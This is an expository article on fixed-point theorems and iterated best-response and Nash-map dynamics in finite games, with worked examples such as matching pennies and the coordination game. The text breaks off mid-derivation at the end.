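# Fixed-Point Iteration in Games: What Brouwer and Kakutani Guarantee, and When Simultaneous Updates Converge

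## Games, strategy simplices and update maps

Fixed-point iteration in games is the repeated application of a rule by which players revise their strategies in response to one another. A fixed point is a combination of strategies that the rule leaves unchanged. For a suitable rule, the fixed points are exactly the game's Nash equilibria, the situations in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. John Nash used this link in 1950 and 1951 to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. His proofs rest on the theorems of Kakutani and Brouwer, which guarantee that a fixed point exists. Neither theorem describes what happens when players apply the rule repeatedly from an arbitrary start. Play may settle at an equilibrium, circle one forever or drift away from it, depending on the game, the rule and the order in which the players move.

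### Finite games and mixed strategies

A finite game has finitely many players, each with a finite list of actions and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, called the actions pure strategies, and game theorists still do. He assumed that each player acts independently, without communicating with the others.

Matching pennies is a two-player zero-sum game in which each player shows a coin, heads or tails up. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the coins match and loses a point to player 2 if they differ. Each cell of the table lists player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

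| Matching pennies | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In the coordination game the players' interests coincide. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2008), in *Games in Normal Form*, illustrate it with two drivers who approach each other in a country without traffic rules. Both do well if they keep to the same side.

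| Coordination game | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over the player's actions. It gives each action a nonnegative probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. A pure strategy is a mixed strategy that puts probability 1 on a single action. With two actions, one number p between 0 and 1 describes the strategy, so the set of mixed strategies is a line segment. With three actions, as in rock-paper-scissors, the set is a triangle whose corners are the pure strategies, and with four it is a tetrahedron. For any number of actions, the set is called a simplex.

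A profile gives one mixed strategy for every player, and the strategy space is the set of all profiles, the product of the players' simplices. In both games above, this space is a square of points (p, q), where p is the probability that player 1 chooses heads (or left) and q is the probability that player 2 does. The four corners correspond to the four cells of the payoff table. The strategy space of two-player rock-paper-scissors has four dimensions, because each player's simplex is a triangle and it takes two numbers to locate a point in a triangle.

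The product contains only profiles in which the players randomise independently. If two drivers watch the same coin and go left together or right together with probability 1/2 each, they are using a correlated strategy, a case that Barakat (2025) distinguishes in *Introduction to Normal-Form Games and Nash Equilibria*. No point of the square represents this strategy. The centre, (1/2, 1/2), puts probability 1/4 on every cell, including the collisions.

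The fixed-point theorems require the strategy space to be compact and convex. Compact here means that the set has finite extent and includes its edges. The set of numbers strictly between 0 and 1 is not compact because it excludes 0 and 1. Halving every number maps this set into itself but leaves no point fixed, since the only candidate, 0, lies outside the set. Convex means that the line segment between any two points of the set stays in the set. A ring is not convex, and rotating it by a quarter turn maps it to itself with no fixed point.

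A simplex is compact and convex. It is bounded because no probability exceeds 1, and it contains its boundary because probabilities can equal 0 or 1. A weighted average of two probability distributions is also a probability distribution, so the line segment between any two points of the simplex stays inside it. A strategy profile is a list of such distributions, one per player, so applying the same checks to each player shows that the product of the simplices is also compact and convex.

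### Best responses, equilibrium and regret

When players randomise, a player's expected payoff is the average of the cell payoffs, weighted by the probability of reaching each cell. In matching pennies, this is (2p − 1)(2q − 1) for player 1 and the negative of that for player 2. In the coordination game, it is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) for both players.

With q fixed, each formula is a straight line in p. This holds in every finite game: expected payoff is linear in each player's own strategy, though not in all the strategies together, because the probabilities multiply. The reason is that a mixed strategy earns the weighted average of what its actions would earn separately against the same opponents,

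u_i(x) = Σ_a x_i(a) · u_i(a, x_−i),

where x is the profile, x_i(a) is the probability that player i puts on action a, and x_−i stands for everyone else's strategies.

A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against the other players' current strategies. A mixture's payoff is an average of its actions' payoffs and cannot exceed the largest of them, so some pure strategy is always a best response. A mixture is a best response only if all the actions it uses tie for the highest payoff, and in that case every mixture of those actions is also a best response. As Leyton-Brown and Shoham point out, a player therefore has either a single best response, which is pure, or infinitely many. In matching pennies, heads gives player 1 an expected payoff of 2q − 1 and tails gives 1 − 2q, so player 1's best response is heads if q is above 1/2 and tails if it is below. At exactly 1/2,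 every strategy is a best response. Player 2's best response is tails if p is above 1/2 and heads if it is below.

A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others', so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, since the loser in any cell could turn a loss of 1 into a gain of 1 by switching. If q were above 1/2 in an equilibrium, player 1 would play heads for certain, player 2's only best response would be tails, and q would have to be 0, a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out q below 1/2, which would require q = 1. So q must be 1/2, and exchanging the roles shows that p must be 1/2 as well. The coordination game has three equilibria: both left, both right, and (1/2, 1/2), where each player's expected payoff is only 1/2.

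Regret measures how far a profile is from equilibrium. A player's regret is the most they could gain by changing strategy alone. Because expected payoffs are linear in a player's own strategy, it is enough to check the pure strategies. Regret is never negative, and a profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when every player's regret is zero. In matching pennies with p = 0.75 and q = 0.6, player 1's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and heads would give 0.2, so player 1's regret is 0.1. Player 2's expected payoff is −0.1 and tails would give 0.5, so player 2's regret is 0.6. A profile in which no regret exceeds ε is an ε-equilibrium, so this one is a 0.6-equilibrium.

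### Update maps and cycles

An update map is a rule F that turns the current profile into the next one. The iterates from a starting profile x are F(x), F(F(x)) and so on. A fixed point is a profile x that satisfies F(x) = x. A cycle of length k is a sequence of k different profiles that the map visits in order before returning to the first.

The most direct rule is for every player to switch to a best response. When several actions tie, the rule allows a set of responses, so it is a single-valued map only after a tie-break is added. For the rule without a tie-break, Barakat states that a profile is a Nash equilibrium if and only if it belongs to the set of best responses to itself.

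The players can apply the rule simultaneously or one after another. *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2025) defines the simultaneous version, in which player i's action in round t maximises u_i(a_i, a_−i) with a_−i taken from round t − 1. In the sequential version, one player revises at a time, and the next player sees the change before moving. *Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018) uses a sequential version with no fixed order, in which any one player who is not already playing a best response may move next. Simultaneous updates don't require the players to agree on an order. If play stops changing under either version, it has reached a Nash equilibrium, since no player has a better reply.

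Each player still calculates on the assumption that the others will stay put, which may be false when everyone revises at once. If one driver keeps left, the other keeps right, and both switch to match each other, they will still be on different sides, even though each calculated correctly given that assumption.

Matching pennies causes problems even without such collisions. *Best responses*, a page in the documentation for Nashpy, a Python library for two-player games, shows that against a pure strategy, player 1's best response is to copy the opponent's coin and player 2's is to show the opposite. Suppose both players revise simultaneously from (heads, heads).

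| Round | Profile | Payoffs | Who changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (heads, heads) | 1, −1 | player 2, to tails |
| 1 | (heads, tails) | −1, 1 | player 1, to tails |
| 2 | (tails, tails) | 1, −1 | player 2, to heads |
| 3 | (tails, heads) | −1, 1 | player 1, to heads |
| 4 | (heads, heads) | 1, −1 | player 2, to tails |

Play cycles through the four corners of the square forever and never reaches the equilibrium at its centre. The loser's regret is 2 in every round. Starting close to the centre does not help. From (0.51, 0.51), player 1's best response is heads and player 2's is tails, so play joins the cycle after one step. Only the loser gains by switching, so players who took turns, starting with the loser, would visit the same corners in the same order.

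When players use only pure strategies, there are finitely many profiles, so a deterministic update rule must eventually return to one it has already visited and repeat the same loop from then on. A loop of length one is an equilibrium, but loops can be longer. For two players who take turns, *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) draws an arrow from each action to the opponent's best response. A pure equilibrium is then a pair of actions that point at each other. Matching pennies gives a loop of four arrows, from player 1's heads to player 2's tails, then to player 1's tails, player 2's heads, and back to player 1's heads.

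Longer loops are common in larger games. If each player has n actions and the payoffs are independent random numbers, Karelas and colleagues find that the expected number of pure equilibria is 1, while the expected number of loops of all lengths grows like half the natural logarithm of n. The length of the longest loop is typically of order √n.

### Attracting and repelling fixed points

A fixed point is attracting if all iterates that start close enough converge to it, and repelling if nearby iterates move away. For a map of one variable, the slope determines which. *Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Galor, 2005) begins with the straight-line map y → ay + b, where each step multiplies the distance from the fixed point by |a|. If a is 0.5, the distance halves at each step. If a is −0.5, it also halves, but the iterates alternate sides. If a is −1, they alternate between two values forever, and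 if |a| is greater than 1, the distance grows.

For a curved map, the slope at the fixed point plays the role of a. The point attracts if the slope's absolute value is below 1 and repels if it is above 1. Galor states this test as an exact equivalence, which is correct for straight lines but can fail for curves when the slope is exactly 1. For example, the maps y − y³ and y + y³ both have slope 1 at their fixed point zero, but zero attracts under the first map and repels under the second.

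In the coordination game, for example, suppose that instead of jumping to a best response, each player raises the probability of left by one eighth of left's payoff advantage over right, stopping at 0 or 1. If both players start with the same probability p, the advantage is 2p − 1 and the update is p → p + (2p − 1)/8. Its fixed points are 0, 1/2 and 1, matching the three equilibria. The slope at 1/2 is 1.25, so that equilibrium repels. A start at 0.52 moves to 0.525, then to about 0.531, and after fifteen steps both players play left with probability 1. The fixed points 0 and 1 attract, and any start above 0.9 reaches 1 in one step.

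With several variables, the Jacobian replaces the slope. This matrix of partial derivatives records how much each variable's next value responds to a small change in each current value. Its eigenvalues are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks its eigenvectors. If all the eigenvalues are below 1 in size, the fixed point attracts, and if all are above 1, it repels. If some are below 1 and some above, the point is a saddle, which attracts iterates along some directions and repels them along others. Knill's *Stability* gives a short argument for a linear map with distinct eigenvalues. The starting deviation from the fixed point can be written as a sum of eigenvectors, and each step multiplies each of them by its own eigenvalue.

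Now let the two players in the coordination game start from different probabilities. Write x = p − 1/2 and y = q − 1/2 for the deviations from the centre. The eighth-step update becomes x → x + y/4 and y → y + x/4, with the Jacobian

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| **next x** | 1 | 1/4 |
| **next y** | 1/4 | 1 |

Its eigenvalues are 1.25, for deviations in the same direction, and 0.75, for equal and opposite ones, so the centre is a saddle. The players converge to it from (0.6, 0.4) only because their deviations sum to zero. Any nonzero sum would grow by a quarter at each step.

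Apply the same update to matching pennies. Player 1's advantage from heads is 4y and player 2's is −4x, so an eighth of each gives x → x + y/2 and y → y − x/2, with the Jacobian

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| **next x** | 1 | 1/2 |
| **next y** | −1/2 | 1 |

The eigenvalues are 1 + i/2 and 1 − i/2, where i is the square root of −1. Because they are complex, the map turns every direction in the plane. Knill uses this matrix as an example of instability, and explains that such a matrix acts like multiplication by a complex number, which rotates by that number's angle and stretches by its size. Here the angle is about 26.6 degrees, clockwise, and the size is √(1 + 1/4), about 1.118. Starting from (0.6, 0.5), the players move to (0.6, 0.45), then (0.575, 0.4), then (0.525, 0.3625), and their distance from the equilibrium rises from 0.1 to 0.112, 0.125 and 0.140. They spiral outwards until they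 hit the edge of the square on the sixteenth step.

Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but do not stop it. If the players move by a fraction s of the advantage, the eigenvalues are 1 ± 4si, and their size, √(1 + 16s²), is above 1 for every positive s. A pure rotation has eigenvalues of size exactly 1 and keeps a linear system at a constant distance from its fixed point.

With two variables, we can test whether a fixed point is attracting without computing eigenvalues. The trace is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, and the determinant is the product of the diagonal entries minus the product of the other two. A fixed point passes the test exactly when the determinant is less than 1 and greater than |trace| − 1. The matching pennies matrix fails the first condition because its determinant is 5/4. The coordination matrix fails the second because its determinant is 15/16 and its trace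 is 2, which makes |trace| − 1 equal to 1.

The Jacobian test requires a map that is smooth near the fixed point. The pure best-response rule in matching pennies jumps from corner to corner as p or q crosses 1/2, so it has no Jacobian at the equilibrium and the test does not apply. The test is also local, so a fixed point that passes it may attract only nearby starting points. As Galor notes, a fixed point can attract every starting point only if it is the only fixed point. The coordination game has three equilibria, so no update map that keeps all three fixed can bring every starting point to the same one.

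## What Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems guarantee

An update rule can have no fixed point even when the game has an equilibrium. Suppose both players in matching pennies switch to a pure best response, choosing heads when heads and tails tie. This rule sends every strategy profile to a pure profile, and every pure profile to a different one, so it has no fixed point. Yet the game has an equilibrium in which each player chooses heads with probability one half. Brouwer's and Kakutani's theorems give conditions under which a fixed point must exist. Brouwer's applies to continuous maps, which assign a single point to each point. Kakutani's applies to rules that may assign a whole set, as the best-response rule does without a tie-break.

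### Brouwer's theorem and its conditions

In 1911 L. E. J. Brouwer proved that every continuous map from a nonempty, compact, convex subset of a finite-dimensional space to itself has at least one fixed point. A map is continuous if it sends points near any x to points near the image of x. A compact set in such a space is bounded and closed, and a closed set contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points.

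Each map in the table violates exactly one condition and has no fixed point. *Fixed Point Theorems* (Nachbar, 2022) gives versions of all four maps.

| Missing condition | Set | Map | Why no point stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | numbers above 0, up to and including 1 | x → x/2 | only 0 could be fixed, and the set excludes it |
| bounded | the whole number line | x → x + 1 | every point moves by 1 |
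| convex | a ring | a half turn | every point moves to the opposite side |
| continuous | numbers from 0 to 1 | x → 1 if x < 1/2, otherwise 0 | only 0 and 1 are possible values, and they swap places |

Brouwer's conclusion also holds for some sets that are not convex. A half turn of the ring has no fixed point because the ring has a hole, while a half turn of the full disc fixes the centre. A crescent and a five-pointed star are not convex either, but Nachbar shows that every continuous map from either shape to itself has a fixed point. For the star, a reversible continuous deformation h turns some convex set X into the star. Given a continuous map g from the star to itself, applying h, then g, then the inverse of h gives a continuous map from X to itself. This map has a fixed point x by Brouwer's theorem, so h(x) is a fixed point of g.

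In *A Tutorial on the Proof of the Existence of Nash Equilibria*, Jiang and Leyton-Brown extend Brouwer's theorem from a single simplex to the strategy space of a game, which is a product of simplices, by continuously deforming one shape into the other. For two players with two actions each, the strategy space is a square. They shrink the square until it fits inside a triangle, then stretch it along rays from an interior point until it fills the triangle.

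A map that doesn't meet the conditions may still have a fixed point. The best-response rule in the coordination game jumps as the probabilities cross 1/2, but it has fixed points where both players choose left and where both choose right.

### Why the proof does not locate the point

In one dimension, Brouwer's theorem follows from the intermediate value theorem. Let f be a continuous map from the interval [a, b] to itself, and let g(x) = f(x) − x. Since f(a) ≥ a and f(b) ≤ b, we have g(a) ≥ 0 and g(b) ≤ 0. Because g is continuous, it equals 0 at some x in [a, b], and f(x) = x at that point. In a picture, the graph of f runs from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal y = x.

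The argument also needs a number line without gaps. Minagawa (2025), in *On the (in)equivalence of Brouwer's fixed point theorem and Sperner's lemma*, takes the rational numbers from 1 to 2 and sends those below √2 to 2 and those above it to 1. Because √2 is irrational, the map jumps only at a point outside this set, so it is continuous but has no fixed point.

The picture of a graph crossing the diagonal does not extend to two dimensions. Nachbar explains that the graph of a map from a square to itself is a two-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional cube, and the counterpart of the diagonal is a two-dimensional plane. This plane does not divide the cube in two, just as a line does not divide a room, so the graph could conceivably wind around the plane without touching it.

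A common proof for the triangle, which is the simplex of a player with three actions, replaces the crossing with a counting argument. Divide the triangle into small triangles. If f moves a corner v of one of them, it must lower at least one of v's three coordinates, because the coordinates add up to 1 both before and after. Label v with the number of a coordinate that f lowers. A coordinate that is already 0 cannot fall, so points on the edge where coordinate 3 is zero never receive the label 3, and likewise for the other two edges. Sperner's lemma, published in 1928, states that any labelling with this property produces an odd number of small triangles that carry all three labels, so there is at least one.

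We repeat the construction with finer and finer divisions and pick one fully labelled triangle from each. Because the large triangle is compact, some subsequence of these small triangles converges to a point x*. By continuity, f does not raise any coordinate of x*. The coordinates of x* and f(x*) both add up to 1, so f does not lower any coordinate either, and f(x*) = x*.

For any single division, a finite search finds a fully labelled triangle, but the proof does not locate a fixed point. The triangles from successive divisions may lie in different parts of the simplex. Compactness guarantees that some subsequence of them converges, but it gives no rule for picking one. The proof also does not show how far the triangle found at any finite stage is from a fixed point. It provides no information about where the iterates of f go, because it only evaluates f once at each corner of a grid and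 compares the results.

Some continuous maps have no computable fixed point. A point is computable if a program can approximate its coordinates to any requested accuracy. Potgieter (2008), in *Computable counter-examples to the Brouwer fixed-point theorem*, surveys two constructions on the square. V. P. Orevkov's, from 1963, is a computable rule that moves every computable point, but it does not extend to a continuous map on the whole square. G. Baigger's, from 1985, is computable and continuous on the whole square, so it has fixed points by Brouwer's theorem, but none of them is computable. This cannot happen on an interval, where every computable map has a computable fixed point. Baigger's construction has to turn the direction of motion around continuously, and Potgieter notes that one dimension leaves no room for that.

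*Computability and Analysis, a Historical Approach* (2016) notes the irony that Brouwer championed intuitionism, a philosophy of mathematics that accepts an existence claim only with a construction. According to van Dalen's *Brouwer's ε-fixed point from Sperner's lemma* (2009), Brouwer answered "no" in later life when asked whether his fixed-point theorem was correct, because in general one cannot approximate the fixed point.

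Finite games are simpler than these maps because, if the payoffs are rational, they always have a computable equilibrium. The equilibrium conditions are polynomial equations and inequalities with rational coefficients, and any such system that has a solution has a computable one.

### Kakutani's theorem

In 1941 Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem to set-valued maps. McLennan and Tourky (2005), in *From Imitation Games to Kakutani*, report that he wanted a simple proof of John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the basic result on two-player zero-sum games. Kakutani's theorem concerns a map F that assigns to each point x of a nonempty, compact, convex set X a subset F(x) of X. If every F(x) is nonempty and convex and F has a closed graph, some point x* belongs to its own set F(x*).

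F has a closed graph if, whenever x₁, x₂, … converges to x, y₁, y₂, … converges to y, and each yₙ belongs to F(xₙ), the limit y belongs to F(x). When every F(x) is a single point, this condition is equivalent to continuity on a compact set, so Brouwer's theorem is a special case of Kakutani's.

Player 2's best responses in matching pennies show why the theorem needs both conditions. Let x be the probability that player 1 chooses heads, and let F(x) be the set of probabilities of heads that are best for player 2 in response. Player 2 wants the coins to differ, so F(x) is {1} for x below 1/2 and {0} for x above it. Whether F has a fixed point depends on F(1/2).

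| F(1/2) | Convex values | Closed graph | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0} | yes | no | none |
| {0, 1} | no | yes | none |
| all numbers from 0 to 1 | yes | yes | 1/2 |

If the set at 1/2 is {0}, the rule is the jump from the earlier table. Its graph is not closed, because points just below 1/2 have the value 1 but 1/2 does not. If the set is {0, 1}, the graph contains both limits, but 1/2 is still not in its own set. A player who cannot randomise faces this case, since both choices are best at 1/2 and nothing lies between them. Mixed strategies add every value between 0 and 1 to the set, so 1/2 becomes a fixed point.

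Oyama (2024), in *Fixed Point Theorems*, proves Kakutani's theorem for a simplex by approximating the set-valued map F with a sequence of continuous maps. Each continuous map equals a point in F(v) at every corner v of a fine subdivision and is linear between the corners. By Brouwer's theorem, it has a fixed point, which is a weighted average of its values at the nearby corners. As the subdivision becomes finer, the fixed points, weights and values all converge along a subsequence, and the nearby corners converge to the limit x* of the fixed points. Because F has a closed graph, the limits of the values lie in F(x*). Since x* is a weighted average of these limits and F(x*) is convex, x* lies in F(x*).

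In the matching pennies example, the interpolated maps are ramps that fall from 1 to 0 over shorter and shorter intervals around 1/2. Their fixed points converge to 1/2, the equal-weight average of 0 and 1, which is in [0, 1] but not in {0, 1}.

### Nash's 1950 proof

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, used Kakutani's theorem to prove in about a page that every finite game has an equilibrium, and credited David Gale with suggesting this use of the theorem. In Nash's terms, a profile y counters a profile x if each player's strategy in y is a best response to the other players' strategies in x. Let B(x) be the set of profiles that counter x. An equilibrium is a profile that counters itself, so it is a fixed point of B. Nash then checks that B satisfies Kakutani's conditions on the strategy space, which is nonempty, compact and convex.

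Nash's note leaves it implicit that B(x) is nonempty. This is true because, with finitely many actions, some pure strategy is always a best response. If a player could name any whole number and receive that amount, there would be no best response, because a larger number would always pay more.

Next, B(x) is convex. Any weighted average of two mixtures of a player's best pure strategies is another such mixture. B(x) contains every combination of the players' best responses, so any weighted average of two profiles in B(x) is also in B(x).

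The closed graph follows from the continuity of expected payoffs, which are sums of products of probabilities. Suppose that the profiles x¹, x², … converge to x, that y¹, y², … converge to y, and that each yⁿ counters xⁿ. For every player i and every alternative strategy z,

u_i(y_iⁿ, x_−iⁿ) ≥ u_i(z, x_−iⁿ).

Both sides of the inequality converge as n grows, and limits preserve weak inequalities. Hence u_i(y_i, x_−i) ≥ u_i(z, x_−i) for every z, so y, the limit of the best responses, is a best response to the limiting profile x. This holds even though best responses may jump as the profile changes.

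Kakutani's theorem now guarantees a profile x that belongs to B(x), which is a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, both players are indifferent at the centre of the square, so B maps the centre to the whole square, which contains it. No other profile x belongs to B(x). The tie-break at the start of this section removed this fixed point by replacing the whole square with a single corner.

Oyama lists two further proofs by Nash, both of which replace the jumping rule with a continuous map and need only Brouwer's theorem. The 1951 proof adds probability to actions that beat the current payoff. The proof in Nash's 1950 dissertation instead spreads probability over the actions whose payoffs fall short of the best by less than 1/k, where k is a whole number. Each action receives the weight

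max(0, u_i(a, x_−i) − best payoff + 1/k),

and dividing by the total weight turns the weights into probabilities. Take player 1 in matching pennies with q = 0.6, so that heads pays 0.2 and tails −0.2. With k = 1, the weights are 1 and 0.6, and player 1 plays heads with probability 0.625. With k = 10, tails falls short by more than 0.1 and receives nothing.

Because the weights change continuously, Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point for every k. At that point, every action played with positive probability has an expected payoff within 1/k of the best, so no player's regret exceeds 1/k. As k grows, a subsequence of these 1/k-equilibria converges to an exact equilibrium.

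### When iterates converge

Existence and iteration meet in a short lemma. Let F be a continuous update map, and suppose that the iterates x₀, x₁ = F(x₀), x₂ = F(x₁), … converge to a profile x*. Then x* is a fixed point of F. In the equation

x_{t+1} = F(x_t),

the left side converges to x*, because it is the same sequence one step later. The right side converges to F(x*), because F is continuous. A sequence has only one limit, so F(x*) = x*. Nachbar uses this step to prove that contractions, maps that shrink every distance by at least a fixed factor, have fixed points.

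The lemma fails without continuity. On the interval from 0 to 1, let F(x) = x/2 for x above 0 and F(0) = 1. The iterates converge to 0 from any start, but F has no fixed point.

A limit of iterates is guaranteed to be a fixed point only if the whole sequence converges. Because the strategy space is compact, every sequence of iterates has a convergent subsequence, whatever the map, but the limit of that subsequence need not be a fixed point. In the four-step cycle of matching pennies, for example, every fourth profile is (heads, heads), so that subsequence converges to a profile that is not an equilibrium. A subsequence suffices in the proof of Brouwer's theorem only because the labelling selects points that f moves less and less, which need not be true of iterates.

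For the best-response rule, the closed graph replaces continuity. If all players choose a best response to the current profile at every step, so that x_{t+1} belongs to B(x_t), and the profiles converge to x*, then x* is a Nash equilibrium. Both x_t and x_{t+1} converge to x*, so Nash's condition with xⁿ = x_t and yⁿ = x_{t+1} implies that x* counters itself. This holds for any tie-break, even one that changes from round to round.

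Convergence is a strong assumption when players use only pure strategies, because there are finitely many pure profiles and a sequence of them converges only if it eventually stops changing. The lemma is more useful for mixed strategies and for approximate calculations. If each player's choice at step t falls short of a best response by at most ε_t, and ε_t shrinks to 0, the inequality in Nash's proof holds up to an error of ε_t. Any limit of the sequence is therefore still an exact equilibrium.

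### What existence leaves open

Together with the lemma, the existence theorems ensure that a fixed point exists and that any limit an iterative scheme reaches is a fixed point. They do not guarantee a unique fixed point, show where one lies, ensure that iterates approach it, or bound the number of steps.

A fixed point need not be unique. The identity map fixes every point, the coordination game has three equilibria, and Nachbar gives a cubic map on the interval from 0 to 1 with exactly two fixed points, 1/6 and 2/3. In a precise sense, almost every continuous map on a compact convex set has an odd number of fixed points. On the interval, an even number requires the graph to touch the diagonal without crossing it, as Nachbar's cubic does at 2/3.

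McLennan (2006), in *Fixed Point Theorems*, explains the odd count through the fixed-point index. For a smooth map, the index of a fixed point inside the set is +1 if the determinant of I − J is positive and −1 if it is negative, where J is the Jacobian at that point and I is the identity matrix. The indices of all the fixed points of a continuous map on a compact convex set add up to 1. For the eighth-step update of the coordination game, the determinant at the centre is −1/16, so the index there is −1, which proves that the game has other equilibria.

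The index of a fixed point does not determine whether the point is attracting. For the same update in matching pennies, the determinant at the centre is 1/4 and the index is +1, as it must be for the only equilibrium. Play still spirals away from the centre.

The map f(x) = 1 − x on the interval from 0 to 1 has a unique fixed point, but iteration does not find it unless it starts there. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, and solving x = 1 − x gives 1/2. Every other start alternates forever between two values, since 1 − (1 − x) = x. From 0.3, the iterates are 0.7, 0.3, 0.7 and so on. Starting closer does not help, because the slope is −1 and the distance from 1/2 never changes. For example, 0.499 alternates with 0.501. The two drivers on opposite sides of the road follow this map when each copies the other's old strategy. If the first keeps left with probability x and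 the second with probability 1 − x, each round of copying swaps the two probabilities.

The map f(x) = 1 − x² on the same interval also has a single fixed point, at about 0.618, but iteration moves away from it because the slope there, about −1.24, is steeper than −1. A start at 0.6 moves to 0.64, then to about 0.59 and 0.65, and the swings widen until the iterates approach an alternation between 0 and 1. The one-dimensional proof still gives an easy way to find the fixed point. Since f(x) − x is positive at 0.6 and negative at 0.64, a fixed point lies between them, and repeatedly halving the interval locates it.

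Even when iteration converges, it may be slow, and a small step doesn't mean the point is close to a fixed point. On [0, 1], iterating the map x → x + 0.001(1 − x) converges to its only fixed point, 1, from every start. Each step removes a thousandth of the remaining distance, so halving that distance takes about 693 steps. The first step from 0 has length only 0.001, so a program that stopped once a step was 0.001 or shorter would stop after that step, still almost 1 away from the fixed point.

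Iteration can be guaranteed to converge to a fixed point even when the function is not a contraction. The map y → y − y³ has slope 1 at zero, so it is not a contraction, but its iterates converge to 0 from every starting point between −1 and 1. McLennan's statement that iteration is guaranteed to work only for contractions, though it is often practical for other functions, is therefore slightly too strict.

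## Nash's map and what happens when it is repeated

Nash's 1951 proof, which he called "a considerable improvement" on the one from 1950, replaces the best-response rule with a continuous one, so that Brouwer's theorem is enough. Each player adds probability to the actions that would beat their current payoff, and adds more when the gain is larger. The fixed points of this rule are exactly the Nash equilibria. Players could also apply the rule repeatedly, but in matching pennies this leads away from the equilibrium.

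### The formula and its fixed points

Let x be the current profile. If player i switched to action a while everyone else stayed put, the payoff would change from u_i(x) to u_i(a, x_−i). Write g_i(a) for the gain from this switch, counting a loss as 0:

g_i(a) = max(0, u_i(a, x_−i) − u_i(x)).

Nash's map adds each action's gain to its old probability, then divides by the new total so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

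x_i′(a) = (x_i(a) + g_i(a)) / (1 + Σ_b g_i(b)).

In matching pennies with p = 0.75 and q = 0.6, player 1 would gain 0.1 by switching to heads, and player 2 would gain 0.6 by switching to tails. These gains are the players' regrets, and each player's other action has a gain of 0. The new p is 0.85/1.1, about 0.773, and the new q is 0.6/1.6 = 0.375.

The map is continuous because its denominator is always at least 1 and payoffs and gains vary continuously with the profile. It also sends the strategy space into itself. The remaining step is to show that the map's fixed points are the equilibria.

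One direction is immediate. At an equilibrium no action beats the current payoff, so every gain is 0, the denominator is 1 and nothing changes. The other direction takes more care, because a player might conceivably add probability to several actions and find that the rescaling cancels the additions exactly. Nash ruled this out by looking at the least profitable action among those the player uses, meaning those with positive probability. The current payoff is a weighted average of what the used actions earn, so the lowest earner among them cannot exceed it. Call this action c. Its gain is 0, so its new probability is

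x_i(c) / (1 + Σ_b g_i(b)).

At a fixed point this equals x_i(c). Since x_i(c) is positive, the gains must add up to 0, and since no gain is negative, each one is 0. So no action would give player i a higher payoff than the current one. The same argument applies to every player, so the profile is an equilibrium.

The proof works only if c is played with positive probability. An action with probability 0 and gain 0 keeps probability 0 whatever the denominator is, so its unchanged probability would not rule out positive gains for other actions.

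### Games with two actions each

With two actions, the formula reduces to a short rule. Suppose one action pays d more than the other, and the player uses the worse action with probability w. The current payoff falls short of the better action's payoff by wd, so the better action has gain wd and the worse one has gain 0. The worse action's probability becomes w/(1 + wd). Taking reciprocals gives

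1/w′ = 1/w + d.

Each step adds the payoff advantage to the reciprocal of the worse action's probability.

Becker, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2007) showed in *Dynamics of the Nash Map* that the map behaves in one of three ways in games with two players and two actions each, with the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and chicken as examples. Kitchens (2008), in *The dynamics of 2 by 2 games*, describes the dynamics as trivial in the prisoner's dilemma, elliptic (circling a point) in matching pennies and hyperbolic (like motion near a saddle) in chicken.

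In the prisoner's dilemma, each player has a dominant strategy, one that is better whatever the opponent does. Suppose the players receive 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector receives 3 and the other player 0. Defecting always gives a player exactly 1 more than cooperating. If a player starts by cooperating with probability 1/2, Nash's map lowers that probability to 1/3, then 1/4, and after t steps to 1/(t + 2). Play converges to the only equilibrium from every start, but it takes 98 steps to reduce the probability of cooperating to 1/100, while the best-response rule would reach 0 in one step.

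The Jacobian test cannot detect this convergence, because the map w → w/(1 + wd) has slope exactly 1 at 0.

### Matching pennies

Write x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1, so that the equilibrium is the point (0, 0). For player 1, heads pays 2y more than tails. For player 2, tails pays 2x more than heads. Near the centre, w is about 1/2, and a step lowers the worse action's probability by about w²d, or d/4. So p rises by about y/2 and q falls by about x/2, which gives

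x′ = x + y,  y′ = y − x.

The eigenvalues are 1 + i and 1 − i, both with modulus √2. Each step rotates the profile 45 degrees clockwise around the equilibrium and multiplies its distance from the equilibrium by about 1.41, so the equilibrium repels. The table shows the iterates of the exact map starting from (0.6, 0.5).

| Step | p | q | Larger of the two regrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.200 |
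| 1 | 0.600 | 0.417 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.357 | 0.286 |
| 3 | 0.389 | 0.357 | 0.286 |
| 4 | 0.318 | 0.500 | 0.364 |
| 5 | 0.318 | 0.633 | 0.364 |
| 6 | 0.500 | 0.711 | 0.421 |
| 7 | 0.648 | 0.711 | 0.421 |
| 8 | 0.729 | 0.500 | 0.457 |

After eight steps, play has made one full turn and p has moved from 0.6 to 0.729. The spiral widens more slowly as it goes, and the reciprocal rule shows where it stops. Start from x = a and y = 0, with a positive. Player 1's actions tie, so x stays at a, while player 2 moves to y = −a/(1 + a). At the next step player 1 shifts towards tails, and the rule gives

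1/(1 + x) = 1/(1 + a) + a/(1 + a) = 1,

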